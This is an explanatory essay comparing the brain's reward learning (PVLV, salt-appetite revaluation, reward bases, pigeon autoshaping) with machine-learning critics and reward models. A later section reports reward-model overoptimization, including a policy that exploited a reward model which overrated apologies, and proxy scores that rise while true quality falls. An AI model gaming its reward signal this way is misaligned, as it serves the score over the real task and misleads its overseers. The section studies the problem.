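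Mollick and colleagues still distinguish their rule from TD learning. Their rule's target is the neurons' activity, which also depends on other inputs and on competition between neurons. This target doesn't explicitly contain a sum of expected future rewards, so the neurons do represent something different than they would under TD learning. But the rule does train earlier predictions on later ones, so the claim that PVLV doesn't bootstrap fits the 2007 version much better.

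O'Reilly and colleagues had kept dopamine out of the amygdala's learning rule because a cue's own dopamine burst could increase the cue's value. The larger value would then cause a larger burst, and the connections would soon reach their maximum. The revised rule avoids this by using the input from one step earlier, when the cue had not yet come on. This delay also fits the observation that conditioning generally requires a cue to start at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before the outcome.

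The ventral striatum now learns from dopamine directly:

change in connection = learning rate × dopamine effect × input × (own activity or signal from the basolateral amygdala, whichever is larger)

A dopamine burst strengthens the D1 neurons that predict food. These neurons then inhibit the next burst, and they stop learning when no burst is left. The signal from the amygdala starts this process before the neurons respond on their own. Another group of striatal neurons responds as soon as a cue appears and can raise or lower dopamine through the habenula.

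This second group helps the model explain a later result. When Campbell and colleagues silenced the lateral nucleus accumbens in mice, the dopamine response to expected water increased, as both versions of PVLV predict, but the response to the odour cue decreased. The 2007 version does not predict this decrease, because in that version the amygdala produces the dopamine burst at the cue and the ventral striatum only inhibits dopamine.

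### Sign-tracking and goal-tracking

Animals that learn the same link between a cue and food can behave differently. *Sign-trackers* approach the cue and handle it, while *goal-trackers* go to the place where the food will appear. Many animals fall in between.

Sign-trackers and goal-trackers also differ in their dopamine responses. Mollick and colleagues describe an experiment by Flagel and others in which food came about 8 seconds after the cue began. In sign-trackers, dopamine in the ventral striatum rose strongly at the cue, and the response to the food almost disappeared. Goal-trackers had a weaker dopamine response to the cue and kept more of their response to the food. This is hard to explain with a single critic, because goal-trackers clearly learned that the cue meant food.

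PVLV can reproduce the difference when its two systems are adjusted separately. Mollick and colleagues gave simulated sign-trackers a more precise timing signal, which let the striatum cancel more of the response to food. They also strengthened the cue's effect on dopamine through the striatum. The simulated responses resembled the recorded ones, but Mollick and colleagues had chosen both settings to produce that resemblance. They tentatively suggest that the animals may differ in how well they bridge a long delay, since the dopamine response to expected food normally shrinks very little when the delay is longer than about four seconds.

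Evidence from brain damage is a better test because it doesn't depend on these settings. In the model, the amygdala causes the burst at the cue, and this burst reinforces approaching the cue. The burst at the food usually comes too late to reinforce the approach. Damage to the central amygdala should therefore prevent animals from learning to approach a cue but leave an established habit intact. O'Reilly and colleagues cite experiments that found both results. Mollick and colleagues predict that such damage would also make sign-trackers and goal-trackers behave more alike.

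### Second-order conditioning and the backward shift

In the 2007 version, the central amygdala can't support second-order conditioning because food is neither present nor due when the familiar cue comes on. O'Reilly and colleagues instead proposed that the dopamine burst at the familiar cue trains other areas, which link the new cue to the animal's reaction or to the familiar cue. Damage to the basolateral amygdala, but not to the central amygdala, interferes with second-order conditioning, as this account requires. The account also fits the experiment in which suppressing the burst at a familiar cue impaired rats' learning about the sound that came before the cue.

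A critic and the 2007 model predict different results if experimenters then extinguish the familiar cue. In the model, the new cue has no value of its own in the central amygdala and can cause a burst only by bringing the familiar cue to mind, so its burst should disappear too. A critic has already stored a separate value for the new cue, so the burst should remain until further experience corrects that value. O'Reilly and colleagues knew of no recordings that had tested this. Animals usually keep reacting to the new cue, which is easy to explain with a critic. PVLV can also account for it if the brain has linked the new cue directly to the reaction, but the 2007 simulation included only links between cues.

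O'Reilly and colleagues also argued that a critic should learn the value of a third cue from the second as easily as it learns the value of the second from the first. They found no reports of such third-order conditioning, and two publications that discussed it described it as weak at best. This is some evidence against a critic, but a critic that discounts future reward would also assign less value to each additional cue. If each cue comes 5 seconds before the next and γ is 0.9 per second, value shrinks by about 41 per cent at each link. It shrinks further because the familiar cues lose value whenever they occur without food.

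The 2020 version lets the amygdala learn second-order conditioning with the help of dopamine. Mollick and colleagues simulated this along with phenomena such as extinction, blocking and learning to avoid punishment. But nothing obvious prevents the new amygdala rule from producing higher orders of conditioning too, so the revision weakens the earlier argument against critics.

Neither version of PVLV explains the gradual backward shift of dopamine that Amo and colleagues recorded. In the model, the burst at the cue grows in place, and no burst moves back through the wait between cue and reward. Both PVLV papers came out before these recordings and cited the apparent absence of a shift as evidence for the model, although O'Reilly and colleagues said that a reliable shift would support TD learning. Jeong and colleagues did not find a shift, so it is not settled whether one reliably occurs.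 The 2020 rule trains earlier inputs towards later activity, so it could perhaps produce a shift if different neurons were active at each moment of the wait. But in the simulations, the cue gives the amygdala the same input until the reward arrives.

### Byrnes's change of position

Byrnes adopted PVLV's central claim in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). He argued that the brain as a whole can behave as if it used TD learning, although no part of it does. In his account, a predictor trained on labels forecasts the reward in the next moment, and the brain subtracts this forecast from the actual reward to get the dopamine signal.

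Such a brain never calculates a sum of future rewards. Byrnes accepted this, because people are bad at adding up pleasure and pain over time. He gave the example of a restaurant that serves a delicious meal but requires a frightening drive. After a few visits, the plan to go there would activate a predictor of fear and a predictor of tasty food, and the innate circuits would weigh the two.

In January 2023 Byrnes added a notice that the article contained important errors and referred readers to a later series. That series includes the long-term predictor, so he had brought back bootstrapping, but not the sum of future rewards.

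## Salt appetite and values that change without new learning

If innate circuits weigh separate predictions of food, fear and other outcomes, a new bodily need should immediately change how an animal responds to a familiar cue. If a critic instead stores a single value for the cue, the response should change only after the animal learns a new value. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a salt experiment for which the two accounts predict opposite behaviour.

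### The experiment

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 female rats with a tube that delivered liquid straight into the mouth, because rats won't usually drink very salty water. Three metal levers could come out of the wall, each with a different sound. After the first appeared, the rat received a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. The second came before a squirt of sugar solution, and the third came before nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

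The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the brain's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day the rats saw the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it and within seconds sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Over 80 per cent of them also made the licking movements that rats make when they taste something pleasant, though their mouths were empty. They approached the sugar lever no more than before and still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or more attracted to levers in general.

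Later that day, Robinson and Berridge let the salt solution follow the lever again. The rats showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the taste as on any earlier day, and less than half as many signs of disgust. But tasting the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it already was. Five days later, when the rats' sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

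Twelve rats is a small group, but each rat was compared with itself and the change was very large. Earlier experiments support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes rats that had tasted salt mixed with a sour or bitter flavour. Once they were short of sodium, they sought out that flavour without the salt, before they had tasted salt while sodium-deprived.

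Robinson and Berridge measured brain activity in 21 other rats using Fos, a protein that neurons make after intense activity. The rats were in a normal state, salt-deficient only, deficient and tasting salt, or deficient and looking at the salt lever. Compared with normal rats, the deficient rats that saw the lever had 1,700 per cent more Fos in the front part of the nucleus accumbens shell and over 450 per cent more in the ventral tegmental area, which contains dopamine neurons. Deficiency alone had smaller effects in fewer areas. Fos also increased in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes, but with only about five rats per condition the increase was not statistically significant. The reported areas do not include the amygdala.

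The rats that saw the lever may also have moved about more, which could account for some of this activity. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, cite an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by using a sound as the salt cue, since rats could not approach it. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, still fired most when the salt cue and the deficiency occurred together. Whether dopamine causes the appetite is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' response to salt depends on the body's sodium balance, but that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite.

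### Why one stored number is not enough

The argument against a simple critic goes like this:

1. A simple critic stores one number for each cue. After 50 pairings with a disgusting taste, the number for the salt lever is negative.
2. The number changes only through an error, which requires a new outcome or a new estimate of what comes next.
3. Between the end of training and the lever's first appearance in the test, the rats had no such experience with the lever, so the number was still negative.
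4. An animal that acts on a negative value avoids the cue, but the rats approached it. Something other than this number must have controlled their behaviour.
5. Only the salt lever became more attractive, so the rats' brains had stored the fact that it meant salt, not just that it meant something bad.
6. The rats had never tasted strong salt while deficient, so they could not have learned from experience that it would be good. That knowledge was probably innate.

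Most of this argument also applies to a reward model that gives each cue a single score, since the lever's score would have stayed bad until new labels arrived. A predictor of the rats' innate reaction would also fail if that reaction was disgust. The salt made the rats gape during training, so a predictor trained on gaping should have made them gape at the lever, but they licked instead. The useful predictor must have been trained on something that stayed the same in both bodily states, such as the taste of salt.

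Adjusting the stored value to the body's state does not solve the problem. In one version of the model by Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, the brain adds the logarithm of a factor κ to the learned value of the outcome. If salt has a learned value of −1, then κ = 1 leaves it at −1, and κ = 7.4 raises it to +1. But the same κ would raise the value of sugar from +1 to +3, and the rats' response to the sugar lever did not change. In another version, κ multiplies the value, but no positive κ can make −1 positive. Dayan and Berridge point out that the brain has to know which outcome to expect before it can apply the right κ. A critic's stored value doesn't contain this information.

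### Byrnes's interpretation

Byrnes thinks the learned predictors gave the same output before and after the injections, a prediction that salt was about to arrive. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, he proposes that innate circuits combine this output with signals about the body's sodium. The expectation of strong salt then produces negative valence if the animal has enough sodium and positive valence if it is deficient. Sodium deficiency can be fatal, so it makes sense for the genome to specify this rule instead of leaving each animal to learn it.

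The valence predictor, which Byrnes considers the brain's critic, had learned only from disgusting experiences with the lever, so its prediction should still have been low. In his account, the innate circuits can override that prediction because another predictor signals that salt is coming. The experiment therefore shows that a critic's prediction can be overridden, not that rats lack a critic.

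Dayan and Berridge consider a similar mechanism, based on Pavlov's idea that a cue comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the outcome. They call the rats' response "model-based", meaning it uses knowledge of which outcome follows which cue. Byrnes dislikes the term because it groups an innate rule in the hypothalamus with the flexible model of the world that the cortex learns. Dayan and Berridge cite a finding that supports his distinction. Rats without a neocortex can still change their response to something they have learned about salt when they become salt-deficient.

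Animals do not always adjust so quickly. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and disconnected both devices. Only the rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more than they pulled the chain. Psychologists call this kind of experience *incentive learning*.

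Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the difference. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it retracted. Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press the lever, walk to a container and open its flap before they could drink. Balleine found that rats trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food. A later experiment confirmed that incentive learning matters more for actions further from the outcome.

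According to *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade quickly with delay and distraction, while predictions of valence extend much further ahead. But this fading doesn't follow from Byrnes's long-term predictor, whose output should stay steady until the next override. He suggests that the valence predictor can predict further ahead because it occupies perhaps 20 per cent of a rodent's striatum and related areas, while each specific predictor occupies a tiny fraction of a per cent.

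Byrnes illustrates the difference with a story from Dickinson. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon and later vomited after drinking too much wine. The next morning he went looking for watermelon and felt sick only when he got close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified, because once Dickinson had gagged on the fruit, even thinking about eating it while far from the stalls would probably have made him feel sick. So some specific predictions may reach further than Byrnes first proposed, at least in people.

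A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague suggests that a specific prediction can affect behavior without being tied to a particular action. For some rats, pressing a lever opened a door to salt water, while a door to plain water opened by itself. For others it was the other way round. When the researchers made the rats sodium-deficient, both groups pressed the lever equally often, and rats that had received more salt water during training pressed more. Byrnes thinks the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that their innate circuits responded with positive valence, which encouraged whatever the rats thought of doing, including pressing the lever.

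### Giving a critic information about the body

A critic that takes the state of the body as an input could learn that water is worth more to a thirsty animal. This works for hunger and thirst, which every laboratory rat has experienced, but not for a completely new state. Suppose the critic adds a learned weight of −1 for the salt lever to a weight for sodium deficiency. The second weight is still 0 because the rat has never been deficient, so the lever is still worth −1. If the critic instead stores a separate value for each combination of lever and bodily state, the value of the salt lever in a deficient rat is still 0, and the rat should ignore the lever rather than rush towards it.

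Byrnes raises a possibility against his own interpretation, which is that a critic could produce this result by generalising from similar experiences. The rats had probably been slightly short of salt now and then, and their feed probably tasted slightly salty, so they could have learned that salt is good when they need it. He does not think this is the most likely explanation, but the experiment does not rule it out. The rats would have had to generalise from a faint taste in food to a solution that had disgusted them at least 50 times, which would be a large step.

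Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build bodily needs into the reward itself. They define an animal's *drive* as the distance between its current bodily state and an ideal state, and then define reward as the reduction in drive:

reward = drive before the outcome − drive after the outcome

Suppose the ideal sodium level is 10 and a squirt of salt adds 4. For a rat already at 10, the squirt increases the drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. For a rat at 5, it reduces the drive from 5 to 1, so the reward is +4. This explains why the same taste can be disgusting one day and pleasant the next.

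Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic theory doesn't by itself explain why the rats approached the lever before they tasted anything. In their model, the learner treats the body's state as part of its situation, so it still has to learn what the lever is worth in each state. A rat could skip that learning if it expected the lever to bring 4 units of salt and worked out the reward from its current sodium level, but then it would be predicting a specific outcome, as Byrnes proposes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to sodium appetite by combining the taste of sodium with the body's need for it, but this mainly concerns what happens once salt is in the mouth.

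Keramati and Gutkin also prove that maximising discounted reward keeps the body close to its ideal state, provided γ is below 1. Without discounting, an animal whose sodium fell from 10 to 4 and later recovered would get rewards of −6 and then +6, the same total as if it had stayed at 10 throughout, even if the low sodium had been dangerous.

Their theory also covers anticipatory reactions. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but in one experiment the drop disappeared over eight days when a cue came before each injection. On the ninth day the cue came without alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the model, the animals learn to warm themselves because it keeps their temperature closer to the ideal. A predictor that used the body's innate response to cooling as its training label could learn the same reaction, so it fits this finding just as well.

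### Separate predictions reweighted by need

A better reply is to let the critic predict outcomes and calculate their value afterwards. A *successor representation* stores how much time the learner expects to spend in each later situation, with less weight on times further in the future. The learner calculates a value by multiplying each of these weighted times by the situation's current reward and adding up the results. If the reward for tasting salt changes, the value of the lever changes immediately.

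*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that the brain could learn a predictive representation with much the same machinery as an ordinary critic. However, *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* notes that the representation adapts poorly when the sequence of events changes. If the salt lever began to deliver sugar, for example, the rat would have to learn from experience to expect sugar.

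Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simpler method, in which a separate critic predicts each type of reward. Each critic learns from its own TD error, calculated from that type of reward alone. The brain then multiplies each critic's prediction, V, by a weight m, which reflects the body's current need, and adds the results:

total value = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the trained salt critic predicts 1 unit of salt after the salt lever, and the trained sugar critic predicts 1 unit of sugar after the sugar lever. A unit of sugar is always worth +1. A unit of salt is worth −2 to a rat with enough sodium and +1 to a sodium-deficient rat.

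| Lever | Predicted salt | Predicted sugar | Value with enough sodium | Value when deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | 1 × (−2) + 0 × 1 = −2 | 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | 0 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Third lever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The salt lever becomes attractive even though neither prediction has changed, and the other levers keep their values. An ordinary critic would still give the salt lever a value of −2. With a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate would rise to −0.5 after the deficient rat first tasted the salt, and would become positive only after the second taste, when it would reach 0.25.

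If the weights never change, the total equals what an ordinary critic would learn, so the two models differ only when needs change. The method also uses less memory than a successor representation. In Millidge and colleagues' example, a grid of 36 squares with three types of reward, it stores 3 × 36 = 108 values, while a full successor representation stores 36 × 36 = 1,296.

Reward bases keep the critic but drop the assumption that it stores a single value. They also need innate knowledge, because a rat that has never been salt-deficient can't have learned that the weight for salt should change from −2 to +1. In this respect the model is close to Byrnes's. The main difference is that each of Millidge and colleagues' predictors is explicitly a TD learner that estimates a discounted sum. The salt experiment is evidence about what the brain predicts, but it can't show whether the brain learns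 to estimate a discounted sum, because a predictor trained only on the taste of salt would have made the same prediction for the lever.

A weighted sum can also be too simple for bodily needs. Suppose a rat's sodium is 1 unit below the ideal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, 1 unit of salt gives a reward of +1, but 4 units overshoot the ideal by 3 and give a reward of −2. With a weight of 1, the reward-bases model would value the larger dose at +4. The weight would have to depend on the amount of salt as well as on the rat's need.

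Millidge and colleagues predict that individual dopamine neurons respond more to some types of reward than to others. They reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from a monkey that saw cues for juice and banana. Some neurons responded most to cues for food, some responded most to cues for juice, and some followed the monkey's overall preferences. This fits the model, but the researchers call the test preliminary because all the neurons came from one animal.

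### Devaluation by satiety

The more common way to change an outcome's value is *devaluation*, which means making a reward less attractive, often by letting the animal eat its fill. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that this quickly reduced the dopamine response to a food cue in the core of rats' nucleus accumbens, without any new pairing of the cue with the food. If a critic had one fixed value for the cue, the response would not have changed. But the rats had been full many times before, so a critic with hunger as an input could have learned to expect less from food when they were full. Satiety is therefore weaker evidence than a completely new need.

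Satiety can also be specific to one food, which general hunger cannot explain. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* describes a neuron in a macaque's orbitofrontal cortex that gradually stopped responding to glucose as the monkey drank it until full. The neuron kept responding to blackcurrant juice, which the monkey still liked.

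Several kinds of evidence link this flexibility to the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala. According to *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates*, both areas respond less to a cue that predicts a food's smell after people have eaten their fill of that food. When researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the network around the orbitofrontal cortex, people kept choosing cues for smells that had lost their appeal. They still rated the smells normally, so they seem to have had trouble using the smells' new value when they saw the cues.

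*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* reports that damage to the basolateral amygdala makes rats' behaviour less sensitive to devaluation. This fits the view that the area helps store memories of particular rewards. The role of the orbitofrontal cortex depends on the task. In *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, Panayi and Killcross (2018) found that damage to its outer part disrupted the effect of devaluation when a cue predicted food, but not when rats had to perform an action to get it.

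The orbitofrontal cortex and basolateral amygdala may not be essential for every need, because rats without a neocortex can still adjust to a new salt appetite. Innate circuits may be able to revalue a few vital outcomes such as salt, while these two areas handle finer distinctions between foods. Dayan and Berridge leave open how many outcomes the areas beneath the cortex can revalue on their own.

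After long training, devaluing a food sometimes has no effect, and animals keep seeking it, as they would if they were acting on a stored value. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the animal may instead still be predicting an outcome, but the prediction has become vague. An animal that expects "something tasty" rather than watermelon would not be put off by an aversion to watermelon.

Second-order conditioning offers a more direct test of reward bases. Suppose a tone comes before the salt lever, but no salt follows. The salt critic should learn to predict salt from the tone, because the critic's target includes the lever's salt prediction. The tone should then become attractive along with the lever when the rat needs sodium. In the experiments that Dayan and Berridge review, the effects of cues paired directly with an outcome changed as soon as the outcome's value changed, but the effects of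 second-order cues changed less. This is easier to explain if bootstrapping gives earlier cues a general value or a reaction rather than a full prediction of the particular outcome.

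## How reward models fail, and whether the brain's predictors fail that way

Every reward model overrates some answers. These errors would do little harm if engineers only used the model to predict people's choices. In reinforcement learning, however, the model's output is the reward, so training makes overrated answers more likely, just as it does good ones. As training continues, more and more of the policy's answers are ones the reward model overrates. Later rewards come from the same model, so only new labels can correct the mistake. Engineers call this failure *overoptimization*.

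*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy then exploited. The error did harm because it favoured some answers over others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer equally would be harmless.

### True scores that rise and then fall

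To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know how good the answers really are, but asking people to judge thousands of them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model instead of people. This "gold" model, from the InstructGPT project, had 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

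They did this in two ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the original one. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

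best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The original policy scores 0. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in the best-of-n curve:

| Answers the proxy picks from | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
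| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Among about 24 million answers, the one the proxy scores highest would be no better than one picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started to fall later. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The usual penalty on KL divergence from the original policy worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

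Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will go on rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus noise, and that the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy's score.

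### Newer reward models and fresh labels

The same pattern appears in recent systems. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions with rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. On a separate set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds the pattern consistent across training methods and model sizes.

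Some reward models fail worse than others when a generator is trained on them. *MEND* (2026) trained an image generator on a model that scores how beautiful a picture is. The beauty score rose from 5.2 to 9.7, but the scores from every other evaluator collapsed. Training on another reward model, PickScore, did much less damage. The score from an evaluator not used in training rose from −6.58 to 2.93 in the first 50 updates, then to 3.34 over the next 150.

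More labels improve a reward model, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but it also implies that each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

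Collecting labels on the policy's current behavior may work better. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of splitting the same distance d into k rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new reward model for each round. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than after a single round. With β at 0.25, a distance of 4 and four rounds, the gain is about 1.4. They expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short.

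Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi ran four such rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, a gold model compared the current policy's answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy. Training the proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains became small after the third. Restarting from the original policy each round was also safer, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one proxy often failed to recover.

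An animal's situation is more like these repeated rounds than like training on a fixed proxy. Each meal provides a new label for what the animal has just done, so errors should last mainly where its behaviour produces no labels.

### What the labels leave open

Two reward models trained on the same labels can still reward different things. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading, publicly available reward models, each built from a Llama or Gemma language model. Earlier work used two such models, trained by the same developer on the same human preferences, to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

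Christian and colleagues extended this to 54 versions of the question and to lists of words that psychologists use to measure values. Reward models based on Llama gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". The difference was medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before preference training.

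The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped shrinking before it closed. It took around 100,000 comparisons or more to largely overcome the difference. Two models that another team trained with a different method still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. The experiments covered only a few kinds of value and mainly one-word answers, so they don't show how much the difference matters in longer answers.

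When a reward model is trained on a comparison between two answers, the comparison directly constrains only the scores of those answers. Its effect on other scores depends on what the network already represents as similar. The same should be true of a predictor in the amygdala that takes its input from the cortex. Two dogs could eat the same meals and still differ in which unfamiliar foods make them salivate, because their cortexes had learned from earlier experience to group things differently. A critic would start with the same bias, but once the dog ate the new food, the outcome would begin to correct it. The meal would also correct a reward model's bias if it supplied a label, so the bias distinguishes a reward model from a critic only if it remains after real outcomes.

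### What to expect from a reward model in the brain

Suppose a predictor in the amygdala has learned to output 1 when a light signals food, and the brain uses this output as a reward for approaching the light. Then the food stops coming. If the predictor gets no new labels, its output stays at 1 and every approach brings the same reward as before, so the animal should keep approaching. A critic with a learning rate of 0.2 would lower its estimate from 1 to 0.11 after ten trials without food.

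But a reward model's output would fall just as fast if the brain's innate circuits treated each missing meal as a label of 0. Persistence is therefore a sign of missing labels, not of reward models in general. Byrnes's model allows both cases, because the innate circuits can override the predictor with a 0 or leave its output alone.

Conditioning experiments also test only part of the failure that Gao and colleagues measured. Their proxy could pick from 60,000 answers, some unlike anything in its training data. A pigeon in a box with one light has little to search through, and its predictor has had many labels for that light. Such an experiment can show whether an outdated prediction still attracts the animal, but not whether the animal would seek out new things that its predictor overrates.

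### Pigeons that peck away their food

Pigeons will peck a key that lights up before food, even when the food comes whether they peck or not. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the original experiment by Brown and Jenkins, in which 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the lit key within 160 trials. Most first did so between trials 20 and 40.

In *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*, Williams and Williams (1969) used *omission training*, in which pecking the lit key turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial. Most of the birds kept pecking, though less than they otherwise would have, and so lost a lot of food.

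A pigeon can keep pecking the light when pecking cancels the food, even without a bad reward model, because food still follows the light whenever the bird holds back. Suppose the bird's chance of pecking equals the predicted chance of food after the light. If the prediction is 1, the bird always pecks, food never comes, and the prediction falls. If the prediction is 0, the bird never pecks, food always comes, and the prediction rises. The prediction settles around 0.5, where the bird pecks on half the trials and gets food on the other half. The pecking can therefore continue forever even though the predictor gets a correct label on every trial. A critic's value for the light would settle at the same point.

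With the prediction at 0.5, a peck leads to a TD error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and holding back leads to 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. An actor trained on these errors would soon stop pecking, but the pigeons continue. Some of the pecks must therefore come from a reaction that the actor does not fully control. Hershberger's chicks reacted similarly when they kept walking towards a food cart that their own steps drove away. A reward model could also explain the pecking if reaching the light were rewarding in itself, but this reward would have to outweigh the food the bird gives up.

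The pigeons do learn something about how pecking affects their food. In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each bird two kinds of trials. Pecking a red key cancelled the food, while pecking a white key had no effect on it. Food came equally often on both kinds of trials, so a predictor that registered only how often food followed each colour would have treated the keys alike. The birds were nevertheless sensitive to the rule for the red key, though it did not stop them pecking altogether. This suggests that an action-learning system, such as an actor, competes with the reaction to the light.

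The pecks might also have had a hidden reward. A peck turned off the key light, and on trials with food the light also went out as the food arrived, so a dark key could have become rewarding in itself. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by leaving the light on after a peck. The pigeons still pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials, so turning off the light can't be the whole explanation. It may be part of it, because in another experiment three of four pigeons stopped pecking once their pecks could no longer turn off the light immediately.

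Pigeons also differ in how persistently they peck. A later experiment by Sanabria and colleagues found much less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, reproduced both results with a simulation that combines two systems. One plans ahead and can predict that a peck loses the food. The other uses a TD-like error to attach a value to each object, such as the light, and this value makes the bird more likely to engage with the object. Simulated pigeons that relied mostly on the second system kept pecking, while those that relied mostly on the first tended not to peck. The simulation shows that persistent pecking can come from a critic's kind of learning, without a reward model. It doesn't show that real pigeons work this way, because Lesaint and colleagues tuned the settings by hand to match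 the general pattern.

Omission training changes what rats do at the cue more than it reduces their interest in it. In *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible cue-directed motivation*, Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023) trained rats for 12 days with a lever that came out for ten seconds before each food pellet. The rats bit and grabbed the lever. For the next seven days, moving the lever cancelled the pellet. The rats soon pressed it less, but they still approached and sniffed it, which did not cancel the pellet.

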